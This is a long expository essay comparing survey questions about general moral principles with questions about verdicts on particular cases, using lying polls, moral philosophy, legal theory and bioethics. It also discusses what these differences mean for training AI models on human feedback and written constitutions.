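# Principles or cases: how the form of the question changes what people say they value

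## What it means to ask for a principle or for a verdict on a case

Two ordinary ways to find out what people value are to ask about general principles, such as whether lying is ever justified, and to describe a situation and ask what someone in it should do. The answers are often inconsistent, so anyone studying the public's values gets different results depending on which kind of question they ask. Philosophers, psychologists and survey researchers disagree about which answer should count.

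Lying is a simple example. In Ipsos' *Lying Study* (2006), a poll of 1,000 American adults for the Associated Press, interviewers asked whether lying is sometimes or never justified, and 52 percent said never. The interviewers then read out a list of situations, and 65 percent of the same people said that lying to avoid hurting someone's feelings was often or sometimes okay. The two figures add up to 117 percent, so at least 17 percent of respondents gave both answers. Ipsos' *Lying Topline* (2016), an online repeat with 1,006 adults, found that 36 percent said never and 76 percent accepted lying to spare someone's feelings, an overlap of at least 12 percent.

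### Degrees of generality

A principle is a statement about what should be done across many situations. A case is a description of a particular situation in which someone has to make a decision, and a verdict is a person's judgment of what should be done in that case. Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value, such as a survey, a vote, a ranking or an interview. Some writers define values as general. *Measurement and Analysis of Public Opinion* (2022), for example, reserves the word "value" for general moral orientations that are not about any particular object. On that usage, a verdict is at most evidence of a value, so the definition settles part of the dispute.

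Principles and cases differ by degree. A broad principle such as "Be fair" applies to almost everything but decides very little. A narrower rule, such as "Teachers should take the same marks off every late essay," decides more. The most specific question is about a single decision, such as whether a particular teacher should take ten marks off Lena's essay, which came in a day late because she had spent the night at the hospital with her brother. Bioethicists call this narrowing "specification," and *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* describes its wide adoption as a response to how little abstract principles settle by themselves.

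Most survey questions fall between a principle and a case. "Lying about being sick to take the day off work", another item on Ipsos's list, is a narrow rule that covers millions of sick days. Respondents have to imagine a case before judging it, and two respondents may well imagine different ones.

A frame is a way of putting a question that can change the answer without changing the matter asked about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard example, in which people choose differently when they hear of a 90 percent survival rate than when they hear of 10 percent mortality, although the information is identical. Switching from a principle to a case can be more than a change of frame, because a case usually adds facts, and a fact such as Lena's night at the hospital might properly change somebody's mind. Much of the disagreement over which answer to trust is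 about whether a given difference is a framing effect or a response to something relevant.

### When a principle and a verdict contradict each other

Suppose Dana believes lying is wrong. Her friend gives a dull speech at a wedding and asks her afterwards how it went. Dana says it was lovely, and she thinks she did the right thing. Whether she has contradicted herself depends on what she meant by "lying is wrong".

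Dana may have meant her principle without exceptions. On this absolute conception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, every act of the kind is wrong overall, whatever else can be said for it. If Dana approves of even one lie, her verdict contradicts the principle, and she has to give up one of them. She could also rewrite the principle to allow small lies told out of kindness. People often revise principles this way. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* mentions the exception for self-defence that most of us add to the rule against hurting others. The new principle may be better, but what Dana first said is still false if her verdict is right. Logic does not settle whether she should give up the principle or the verdict. Some people would trust the principle and some the verdict, while others would adjust both until they fit, a state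 that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

Dana may instead have meant that lying always counts against an act. A principle of this kind is pro tanto, meaning that it gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The philosopher W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Dana can now say, consistently with her principle, that the falsehood counted against her answer but her friend's feelings mattered more. To contradict the principle, she would have to say that the falsehood did not count at all, or that it made the answer better. A pollster who asks only whether the lie was okay cannot tell these positions apart. A useful follow-up would be to ask whether Dana would have preferred a true answer that was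 equally kind. The pro tanto reading takes several cases to test, because it is compatible with almost any single verdict about what to do. If Dana approved of every lie she came across, it would be hard to believe that lying carried any weight with her.

Finally, Dana may deny that she lied, on the grounds that everyone understands "it was lovely" as a courtesy rather than a report. *Lying is always wrong, most of the time*, the Associated Press story on the 2006 poll, lists some everyday white lies and remarks that "we don't really like calling them that". If Dana is right that this was not a lie, her principle does not apply to the case, so the two do not conflict.

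The wording of Ipsos's questions rules out most of these replies. "Never justified" is an exceptionless principle, and the item about hurt feelings describes the act as lying. Interviewers in 2006 did not offer "depends", yet 5 percent volunteered it, which is roughly what someone with a pro tanto principle would want to say. The 17 percent who gave both answers therefore seem to really contradict themselves. There is some doubt, because some of them may have used "okay" to mean forgivable rather than justified, and people do say "never" for emphasis.

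### Three patterns

In the lying polls, people endorse a principle and reject an application of it. People also do the reverse, rejecting a general idea but accepting most of what falls under it. The best-known example is American opinion on the size of government. In 1964 the opinion researchers Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril commissioned Gallup polls on Americans' political views. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why most Americans are both liberal and conservative*, 50 percent of respondents were ideologically conservative and 16 percent liberal, but 65 percent supported liberal government programmes and 14 percent opposed them. Kenworthy, in *The Good Society*, finds much the same in long-running surveys, where most Americans dislike the idea of big government and most like public insurance programmes.

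Ellis and Stimson (2009), in *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate*, call this a contradiction between conservative symbols and liberal policies. It is a weak one by the test above. A person who calls herself a conservative has not said that every government programme is bad, and she can dislike big government in general while thinking that public pensions are worth the price. Most of these surveys don't contain a general statement strong enough to create a contradiction.

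People can also agree on verdicts while disagreeing on principles. In the 2006 lying poll, 88 percent of respondents said lying on a résumé is never okay, but only 52 percent said lying is never justified. So at least 36 percent condemned lying on a résumé without accepting the general principle, presumably because such a lie harms employers and other applicants.

Judges on one court can agree on who wins a case without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws on the idea in comparing judges with AI models. The judges are only known to agree on the cases they have been given, and their different reasons may lead them to different verdicts on the next one.

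### What a study can show

A study can show that someone's answers contradict each other only if that person answers both questions. Studies that ask everyone both, as Ipsos's polls do, have a within-subjects design. In a between-subjects design, researchers divide people into groups at random and ask each group only one of the questions.

Only the within-subjects design yields pairs of answers from the same person. These pairs must be counted to find the exact overlap, because the totals for each question give only a range. The 2006 totals are compatible with any overlap from 17 to 52 percent. One weakness of the design is that the first answer can affect the second. Someone who has just told an interviewer that lying is never justified may condemn a white lie just to be consistent.

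A between-subjects design avoids that problem and gives a clean estimate of how much the form of the question changes the overall result, which is often all a pollster needs to know. But it cannot show that any individual is inconsistent. If Ipsos had put the general question to 500 people and the question about hurt feelings to another 500, and got the same 52 and 65 percent, no respondent would have answered both questions. A researcher could still argue that at least 17 percent of the public would give both answers if asked, but only by assuming that people answer each question the same way whether or not they have been asked the other, which the design cannot test.

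The inference is even weaker with average ratings. If one group rates lying in general at 6 on a seven-point scale of wrongness and another group rates the white lie at 3, every person in both groups may hold the same pro tanto principle and regard this lie as a mild one. Equal averages do not prove consistency either. Half the public could accept only the principle and the other half only the verdict that follows from it, and the two averages would match.

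### Answers without opinions

Some mismatches may involve no conflict of values, because the person had no settled opinion to report. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which examined how the same Americans answered the same policy questions when asked about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

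Converse proposed that on some issues the public consists of people with perfectly stable opinions and people who answer at random. Three rounds of interviews can test this. Anyone who switches sides between the first two rounds must belong to the random group, so among the switchers the answers in round two should not predict the answers in round three. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the model predicted a correlation of .00 for the switchers and .47 for everyone else. The observed correlations were .004 and .49. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The other questions fitted the model less well, and he acknowledged that a few people had changed their minds.

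Other researchers interpreted the same interviews differently. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, argued that a person's answers can vary around a real attitude, and others blamed the questions for the variation. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum, which seems right. He also reported that many people will give an answer unless they are explicitly offered the option of saying they don't know. When the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7 percent said they did not know. When "don't know" was an explicit option, the figure was 22.4 percent.

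Random answers can make a person's principles and verdicts seem to conflict. A person who tossed a coin for each of the two lying questions would give the contradictory pair one time in four. Few people are likely to be that indifferent about lying, but the risk of random answers is serious on remote policy questions. It may also be greater for principles than for cases. Converse's least stable question was the most ideological in his set, and according to the literature Smith reviewed, answers should be steadier when questions are concrete and close to everyday life.

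AI developers now collect both kinds of answer and train models on both. In training on human feedback, people give verdicts on cases by picking the better of two responses to the same request. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers also write constitutions, which are lists of principles for training or judging a model, and some have asked the public to contribute. Where people's principles and verdicts differ, the two methods will probably train a model to behave differently. Unsettled opinions also cause problems. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data, the majority judgment on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, though removing raters also changes whose values the data represent.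 Verdicts on responses still involve principles, because raters often apply a general criterion such as "helpful", which one may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

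## The view that people should be asked for principles

Dana thinks lying is wrong, but she told her friend that a dull wedding speech was lovely. Some people would say her general opinion is the better guide to her values, because a wedding is a bad place to think about honesty. She was fond of her friend, she had to answer at once, and the truth would have been awkward. A general question about lying removes those pressures.

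### Partiality, emotion and irrelevant detail

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that moral judgments are general even when they seem to be about one act. In a passage that *Making Psychology Normatively Significant* quotes, he writes that if he judges an action right for himself, he implicitly judges it right for anyone whose "nature and circumstances" are the same in the respects that matter. So if Dana approves of her own lie, she should also approve when somebody tells her the same kind of lie. Asking the question in general terms makes it harder for people to favour themselves. But Dana can meet Sidgwick's requirement by treating like cases alike, without stating a principle.

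Peter Singer, a utilitarian who builds on Sidgwick, goes further and rejects some common verdicts. Most people think letting a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes dry is seriously wrong, but buying luxuries instead of saving a starving child abroad is not. Singer suggests that people are responding to distance, which he considers morally irrelevant, and concludes that they are wrong about charity. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) he argues that a better understanding of ethics gives us "grounds for being less respectful" of our intuitions in general. *Making Psychology Normatively Significant* objects that his case rests on consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results, which his opponents reject.

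The pond argument has a similar weakness. Psychologists might show that distance affects people's verdicts, but whether it should affect them is another moral question. Someone could decide that distance does matter, especially on learning that Singer's argument leads to the view that keeping most of one's money is morally comparable to murder.

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, looks for a way to sort reliable judgments from unreliable ones without first deciding which are true. He points out that one can discredit a judgment without refuting it. A person who learns that her disapproval of polygamy comes entirely from her upbringing has less reason to trust it, even though she has gained no evidence that polygamy is permissible. Emotion, self-interest, culture and natural selection can all distort judgments, and because they do so in predictable directions, we can tell which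 judgments to suspect.

Huemer thinks very general judgments are mostly safer. People feel more strongly about particular situations than about abstract principles, just as they give more to one identified child than to many anonymous ones (the identifiable victim effect). Natural selection probably favoured specific behaviour, such as looking after one's own children, and our ancestors did little abstract reasoning that selection could shape. Cultures teach detailed rules about whom to marry and how to greet a stranger, but it is hard to say what ours teaches about the most abstract moral questions.

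Huemer illustrates the difference in emotion by comparing the claim that killing deformed infants is acceptable with the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it. The philosopher Michael Tooley used that principle to defend infanticide. The example can also be used against Huemer, because a person may feel calm about the principle only until she notices what it allows. Her horror at infanticide may then alert her to a mistake.

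Huemer accepts that people overgeneralize. They judge a general claim by the typical cases that come to mind and forget the odd ones. For example, it sounds obvious that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins fire at the same man, and the first bullet to arrive kills him. That bullet caused his death, but without it the other bullet would have killed him. Most people drop the general claim as soon as they hear this.

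If people judge principles by imagining typical cases, they may be predicting their own verdicts on cases when they endorse a principle. The forum post *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* considers this possibility for the Pareto principle, the principle that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. On this reading, finding the principle attractive would be evidence that one would agree with it in particular cases. If one's actual verdicts differed from that prediction, there would be no reason to prefer the prediction.

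Huemer answers that some principles do not depend on typical cases. He calls them formal because they limit how judgments can fit together without specifying what is good or bad. One is that if A is better than B, A is also better than anything worse than B. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. Emotion and upbringing have little influence on judgments about such principles. When people are shown an apparent exception to the first principle, they call it a paradox and keep the principle, whereas they gave up the claim about causes without protest.

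Formal principles can give us reason to doubt verdicts that almost everyone shares. Most people think it would be wrong to run over a child to get two dying passengers to hospital in time. Huemer takes this to reflect a belief that certain ways of harming a person are wrong even when others gain slightly more. Now suppose one act of this kind costs Ann 1 unit of well-being and gives Ben 2, while another costs Ben 1 and gives Ann 2. Each act is wrong by itself, but together they leave Ann and Ben each 1 unit better off, which seems fine. Either two wrong acts can be permissible as a pair, or something is wrong with the belief about harm. Huemer thinks we might have to give up the belief, though he allows that a harm may stop being the forbidden kind when the other act accompanies it. This second possibility seems plausible, since Ann and Ben would presumably both agree to the pair.

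Frances Kamm and other philosophers trust verdicts about cases more than stated principles, because they think verdicts can reflect distinctions nobody has yet put into words. Most people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not let a surgeon kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. A researcher who asked only for principles might hear "save as many lives as possible" or "never kill an innocent person", and neither fits both verdicts. Kamm varies cases like these one detail at a time to find which feature changes the verdict, then tries to state a principle that explains why.

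One reply is that the features may turn out to be silly. Huemer describes how the philosopher Peter Unger used a long series of cases to work out the rules behind people's verdicts. One rule was that when serious loss will result, speeding an object up is harder to justify than slowing it down. Hardly anyone would defend that as a moral principle. So even when a distinction explains people's verdicts, they should make the final decision about it by judging it as a general principle. General questions are still not a good place to start, because few respondents would have thought of the distinction without the cases.

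Even if Huemer is right, his argument gives little support to ordinary surveys of principles. He says that mid-level principles such as "adultery is wrong" have "the worst of both worlds", since they are specific enough to arouse emotion and general enough for people to overlook exceptions. "Lying is never justified" is a mid-level principle, and so are most of the principles one would put in a constitution for an AI model. Formal principles cannot replace them, because nobody could work out what Dana values just by knowing that she accepts all of Huemer's. Formal principles are more useful for checking other answers. A researcher could describe the same lie to Dana twice, changing only the names, and see whether she judges it differently.

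Finding out what is right is also different from finding out what people value. Huemer believes in objective moral facts, and for him a bias is something that leads people away from them. A pollster who only wants to know Dana's values cannot dismiss her verdict at the wedding on that ground. But Dana might reasonably dismiss it herself if she would have condemned the same lie from someone she disliked and agrees that her feelings about the liar should make no difference.

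### Making a rule from one case

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, Schauer (2006) argues that this order tends to produce bad rules. When a court explains its decision, it makes a rule for later disputes, so the judges need some idea of what those disputes will be like. The case being decided is vivid but a poor guide to them. People who have just been through a hurricane overestimate the chance of another, and Schauer thinks judges similarly take the case at hand as typical. Even a judge who knows the case is unusual may start from its facts and adjust too little. Judges also feel pressure to do justice to the parties, so they may choose whichever rule gives the right result for those parties.

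One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire*, a 1999 Supreme Court case about expert testimony. The expert had examined a bald tyre that had been badly repaired more than once, and blamed its failure on a manufacturing or design defect. Schauer argues that the Court made a rule suited to bogus experts without any serious data on how common they were. He admits that he may have chosen unrepresentative cases himself, so his examples show that the problem can happen, but not how often.

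Later cases do not necessarily correct earlier mistakes. A rule that works 99 percent of the time may be very good, but a court that mostly hears about the other 1 percent may think it needs changing. When a bad rule is clear, the side it disadvantages has little hope of winning and will often settle, so the court gets fewer chances to correct the rule.

The verdict in the original case may still have been right. Suppose a school forgives Lena's late essay because she spent the night at the hospital with her brother, and then drops the penalty for anyone with a family reason. The school may have been right about Lena and still have made a bad rule, if most of the family reasons students give afterwards are minor, such as birthday parties. Schauer's argument is therefore a good reason to be wary of inferring general values from a verdict on one striking case, but much less of a reason to avoid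 asking for verdicts.

Considering more cases would help. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin accepts most of Schauer's argument but replies that judges get a wider view by consulting precedents and looking for analogies in earlier cases. Schauer suggests that courts decide narrowly until they have seen enough disputes of a given type, though he warns that the first dispute may still affect how they see the rest.

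People who write rules in advance can make the same mistake. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, observe that such rules increasingly follow notorious and often unrepresentative events. A survey respondent who hears a general question will probably think of an example too, and nobody else will know which one. Schauer replies that a real case probably distorts judgment more, because the judge has to resolve it as well as think about it. He offers part of this as a hypothesis for others to test. The difference may be small in surveys, because a respondent judging an invented case has no real parties to satisfy.

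### Agreeing before anyone knows who will benefit

The political argument for principles concerns what people with different values can reasonably accept from an institution, or from a technology that affects all of them. It therefore does not depend on principles being more accurate than verdicts on particular cases.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that an AI system could learn what to do only by watching people's choices. People sometimes choose badly or maliciously, and those who have known only hardship may have learned to want too little. People's choices also give little information about rare situations such as emergencies. Finally, many different goals would explain the same behaviour, so what people have done does not determine what the system should do next.

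Verdicts on described cases avoid some of these problems, since a researcher can describe an emergency that no respondent has lived through, but they don't avoid the last one. If people approve of Dana's answer about the speech, a model might learn that kind lies are fine in general, only when they are trivial, or only between friends. More verdicts would rule out some of these lessons but never all of them. A principle covers cases that nobody thought to describe, although someone may still have to interpret it when those cases arise.

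Principles are also easier to debate in public. If a developer announces that its model will not lie to spare a user's feelings, people can object before the model is in use and complain afterwards if it lies. If the developer published thousands of verdicts instead, readers would have to guess what it wanted the model to learn from them.

Gabriel's main concern is that some people will impose their values on others. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about morality even if one of them has found the truth. They may still agree on principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Human rights are Gabriel's leading example. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare.

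Agreement is also easier when people do not know whom a principle will favour. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks people in this position would probably want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

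General questions make people's stakes less obvious but don't remove them, because respondents still know a good deal about themselves. A class can discuss the penalty for late essays before term starts, when no one knows the details of any particular case, but a student who is always late already knows which rule he wants. A question about a case involving strangers may obscure people's stakes just as well.

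Gabriel also proposes letting people discuss and vote on principles, which would give the results a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument cannot give them. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which members of the public voted on principles for a language model, was a small step in that direction.

### Agreement on vague principles

People may agree on a principle only because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. Gabriel discusses a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. It found that the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles meant and how to put them into practice. Some people think fairness requires only that AI systems be free of harmful bias, while others think it also concerns who benefits from the technology. The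 ethicist Brent Mittelstadt concluded that the shared wording hid deep political and moral disagreement. Companies and other private bodies wrote the largest share of the documents, so even real agreement among them would have been weak evidence of the public's views.

A defender of principles can reply that these ones were just badly written. Gabriel thinks a good process should produce detailed guidance that leaves few gaps. That is sensible, but detail makes agreement harder to reach, because any precise definition of fairness will have opponents even though almost nobody opposes fairness itself. He also wants a consensus to be stable, meaning that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. Checking this requires asking people what they think of particular cases.

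## The view that people should be asked for verdicts on cases

If people have to look at cases to find out what they meant by a principle, a researcher might as well start with the cases. Dana may be unable to say when a kind lie is acceptable and still have no doubt about whether she was right to tell her friend what she did. On this view, her verdict is the better evidence of what she values, and any principle she offers is an attempt to summarise such verdicts.

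### Casuistry and the National Commission

Casuistry is a method of moral reasoning that judges unsettled cases by comparing them with settled ones. Suppose a school has agreed that Lena should lose no marks for an essay she handed in late after a night at the hospital with her brother. Omar's essay is late because he spent the night at the vet's with his dog. A casuist would ask how the two cases differ and whether the differences matter. Both students faced an emergency, but Omar's involved a pet rather than a brother, and perhaps someone else could have gone. Maxims such as "don't punish people for what they couldn't help" play a part, but the comparison determines how much weight each one gets.

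The method has Roman, rabbinical and Catholic roots. It fell into disrepute after Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuits in the 1650s for making allowances for rich and high-born penitents. Its modern revival owes a lot to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which the US Congress created in 1974. The commission had to say, for example, when scientists could experiment on young children or prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians.

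Toulmin (1982), a philosopher on the commission's staff, describes its discussions in *Equity and Principles*. As long as the commissioners took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones, they came close to agreeing even on detailed recommendations, though many onlookers had expected sharp disagreement. They diverged when they explained their judgments, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin noticed that they were surer of their shared judgments than of the principles that supposedly justified them, which would be odd if the judgments rested on the principles. He came to think that such principles mainly connect a person's moral judgments to her religion or philosophy.

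Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, wrote *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), which retells the story and defends the method. Toulmin had already published the article *The Tyranny of Principles* in 1981. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp (1994) summarises the complaint that inflexible principles produce a gridlock of opposing stands and prevent compromise. Toulmin's example in the 1982 lecture is abortion. People can discuss how to balance competing claims at different stages of pregnancy, but not if one side asserts an unqualified right to life and the other an unqualified right to choose.

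### What the records show

The Commission did agree on some principles. Its *Belmont Report* (1979) lists respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice, and the National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* describes these as the basis of the Commission's recommendations. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) reports that the commissioners chose them at a conference in February 1976, nineteen months before they submitted their report on research with children. One commissioner proposed seven principles, Toulmin himself suggested an eighth about protecting the weak, and another commissioner cut the list to three. Toulmin then wrote the first draft of the *Belmont Report*. In 1977 several commissioners argued that research on children could bring the principles into conflict and that reviewers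 would have to balance them.

Tom Beauchamp, who took over the drafting, remembers an agreement with little content. In HHS's *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview for the US health department's oral history of the report, he says everyone agreed completely on the three terms. But when he asked the staff director what the terms meant, the director wasn't sure, and wasn't sure that the commissioners knew. Beauchamp estimates that the commissioners' discussions of the report fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. They thought their real work was in the roughly sixteen other volumes on specific matters.

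So Toulmin's account is roughly right about ultimate reasons, but it leaves out a layer of vague principles that everyone accepted. It is also hard to know whether the method produced the agreement, because the commissioners worked together for about four years and no similar group started from principles for comparison. They settled narrow rules, such as what kind of consent researchers need before a study of five-year-olds, rather than individual cases. The Commission is therefore good evidence that people can agree on narrow rules without sharing a moral theory, but weaker evidence about how the public would answer a pollster's question about one particular child.

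### Agreeing without a shared theory

Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, from his 1995 article of that name, covers both things the commissioners agreed on. In one form, judges agree on who wins a case but not on why. Citizens might likewise all want to protect an endangered species, some because they think humans have duties to nature and others because the species might yield a medicine. In the other form, people agree on an abstract principle but not on what follows from it. Citizens who would disagree about affirmative action can all vote for a constitution that guarantees equality.

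The Commission's recommendations on children were an agreement of the first form, and its three principles were closer to the second. The AI ethics documents also belong to the second form, because they converged on fairness and transparency without agreeing on what these required.

People who agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it have still decided what to do, at least until a new case divides them. If they agree only on the word "fairness", they leave most of the decision to whoever applies it. Anyone who wants the public to have a say in decisions therefore has a good reason to ask for verdicts. Agreement on outcomes also lets people cooperate without conceding that their religion or philosophy is mistaken.

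That doesn't mean the questions have to be about single cases. Sunstein's lecture *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* begins with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who thought people agree more easily on "intermediate principles" than on first principles. Mill's point supports asking about rules such as "get a parent's consent before testing a vaccine on a child" as much as asking about cases.

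### Reasons that change with the situation

Dana could defend her white lie by saying that lying always counts against an act, though other reasons can outweigh it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects even this weaker kind of principle. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I then discover that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you, not even one that the library's claim outweighs. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an activity, but the crowd's pleasure at a public hanging makes the hanging worse.

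If Dancy is right, it makes little sense to ask people how important honesty is compared with kindness, because neither has a fixed importance. People can only judge whole situations.

One reply is that Dancy has described the reasons carelessly, because "Return what you borrowed to whoever has a right to it" seems to hold for the stolen book too. Dancy would expect the revised principle to have exceptions as well, and philosophers have not settled whether further revision could ever remove them all. A pollster doesn't need to settle this. Even if a principle about borrowing without exceptions exists, most respondents couldn't state it when asked, though they would know what to do about the stolen book.

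But particularism also makes verdicts less useful to a researcher. If the importance of a family emergency can vanish or reverse from one case to the next, the school can learn little about Omar's case from the decision about Lena. Casuists need reasons to work in much the same way across similar cases. Someone who wants to use past verdicts as a guide therefore can't accept the most radical form of Dancy's view.

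### Why a rule does not settle its own application

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is hard to say whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two explanations, both of which Caputo quotes. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they have a "relative indeterminacy of aim". When they banned vehicles they wanted a quiet park, but they had never considered how much quiet they would give up to let children play. The rule may not contain an answer, so somebody has to choose between the two interests when the toy car turns up.

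This is probably the best argument for asking about cases. It suggests that people who endorse a principle often have not yet formed a view about the situations where it is hardest to apply, in which case more careful questions about the principle won't reveal one.

A longer rulebook would help with toy cars, but Ludwig Wittgenstein saw a limit to adding rules. If we need a second rule to tell us how to apply the first, we will need a third to apply the second. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he points out that any action can be interpreted as following a given rule. People eventually have to apply a rule without consulting another, and they can do so because they share training and habits.

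Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes the same argument about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Razeghi draws on work by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who studied data in which raters choose the better of two responses. They sorted the comparisons into those where the stated principles favour the same response, those where principles conflict, and those where no principle favours either response. A large share fell into the last two groups. For example, honesty and kindness may favour different replies to a user who asks whether her weak first novel is ready for publishers. The dataset records only which reply the rater picked. Raters sometimes disagreed even where the principles all favoured the same response.

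A developer can therefore publish a list of principles and leave many of the real decisions to its raters, a practice that Buyl and colleagues call "alignment-washing". Even if the public wrote the list, the raters would still decide how to apply it. Asking the public for verdicts would give the public some of that power. Razeghi's proposals are more mixed, and include narrower principles for particular contexts and written reasons for each choice, like those a judge gives.

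Razeghi also points out that verdicts on ready-made responses may not apply to a deployed model, because it writes its own. The possible error depends on how much the two sets of responses differ, which can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of responses. Suppose people judge 5 percent of the ready-made responses harmful, and the distance between these and the model's own responses is 0.2. The model's harmful share could then be as high as 25 percent. (Razeghi's formula allows 45 percent because it adds twice the distance, which is double what is needed when scores run from zero to a maximum.) The remedy is to collect verdicts on the model's own responses.

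Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares AI models with judges because both draw on the past. A judge extends the pattern of earlier decisions to a new dispute, and a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new request. In both situations the past may support several answers, and the choice between them has to rest on something else, such as justice or policy. The comparison is loose, because a precedent is a decision by someone with authority, and most of the text that models learn from is not. It fits better when developers train or guide a model with deliberate verdicts, as researchers who build case repositories for AI hope to do.

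Caputo wants developers to learn from legal theories about both principles and cases, and doesn't conclude that cases should replace principles. He likens training models on written principles to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles, and case-based methods to Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy.

### Getting from old cases to new ones

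Verdicts on some cases don't determine how to decide others either. Suppose a school describes late essays by five yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was an emergency and whether the student asked for more time. That allows 32 cases. If the teachers give verdicts on ten of them, 22 are still open, and more than four million rules would fit the ten verdicts. Hart made the same point with a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to behave likewise. The son has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses to take off his hat.

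Most of those four million rules are absurd, and the boy will soon guess that the hand is irrelevant. He can do this only because he already has some idea of what matters, which is the basis of Beauchamp's main objection. Facts alone can't show that someone ought to donate bone marrow to a patient who will die without it. That conclusion also needs a value premise, such as that people ought to help others survive in this way. A precedent applies to a new case only if the two are alike in relevant respects, and Beauchamp argues that a standard of relevance is itself a principle. The cases alone can't show which resemblance should count. Omar's night at the vet's resembles Lena's because both involved an emergency, but if his essay had been late because of his brother's wedding, it would have resembled hers because both involved a brother.

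Beauchamp is right that casuists need such a standard, and Jonsen more or less concedes this when he talks of maxims. But people can use a standard without being able to state it, and Kamm's method of varying the details of a case can help uncover it. If the teachers would excuse Omar for a night with a sick neighbour but not for the wedding, the emergency probably matters more to them than the family tie. Beauchamp's argument shows that principles lie behind people's verdicts, but not that people will report those principles accurately when a pollster asks for them.

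His more practical worry is that casuists have no clear way to stop a bad analogy from leading to a series of bad decisions. He blames the decline of casuistry after 1650 on how easily rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions. *Getting Down to Cases*, by the bioethicist John Arras, raises the related problem of deciding which cases are morally significant. In public consultations, that choice gives the organisers considerable power. Arras recommended using long, real cases in sequences that build on one another. This would make a misleading analogy easier to spot, but would also limit how many cases each person could judge.

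Toulmin's own history of Rome suggests another limit. For about three hundred years the city's priests settled disputes without citing rules or giving reasons, which worked because Rome was small and people trusted them. Rules became necessary as the city grew, junior judges took over some of the work and the empire developed a bureaucracy. Toulmin accepts that strangers need rules more than friends do, though he thinks modern institutions rely on them too much. He tells of a disabled woman who ran a telephone answering service from her bed because her benefits didn't cover rent and food. The local office cut the benefits and demanded repayment, and she killed herself. The television reporter on the story called for a new rule, whereas Toulmin wanted officials to be free to make an exception. But claimants also need to know before they take a job how it will affect their benefits, and they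 couldn't learn that from a collection of verdicts on other people's cases. An agency could still ask the public for verdicts and use them to write better rules.

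## The view that neither answer has priority

Some philosophers think everyone should work out their values by using principles and verdicts about particular cases to correct each other, with neither winning automatically. For example, an agency might rewrite its benefit rules after asking the public about particular claimants, but use a principle to correct those verdicts if it noticed that people were kinder to claimants with appealing stories. Some psychologists also deny that either kind of answer has priority, because they suspect that people often had no settled value before somebody asked. The philosophers' view implies that a researcher who finds a mismatch between the two answers should help people resolve it, but if the psychologists are right, people who resolve it may be making up a value rather than discovering one.

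### Working back and forth

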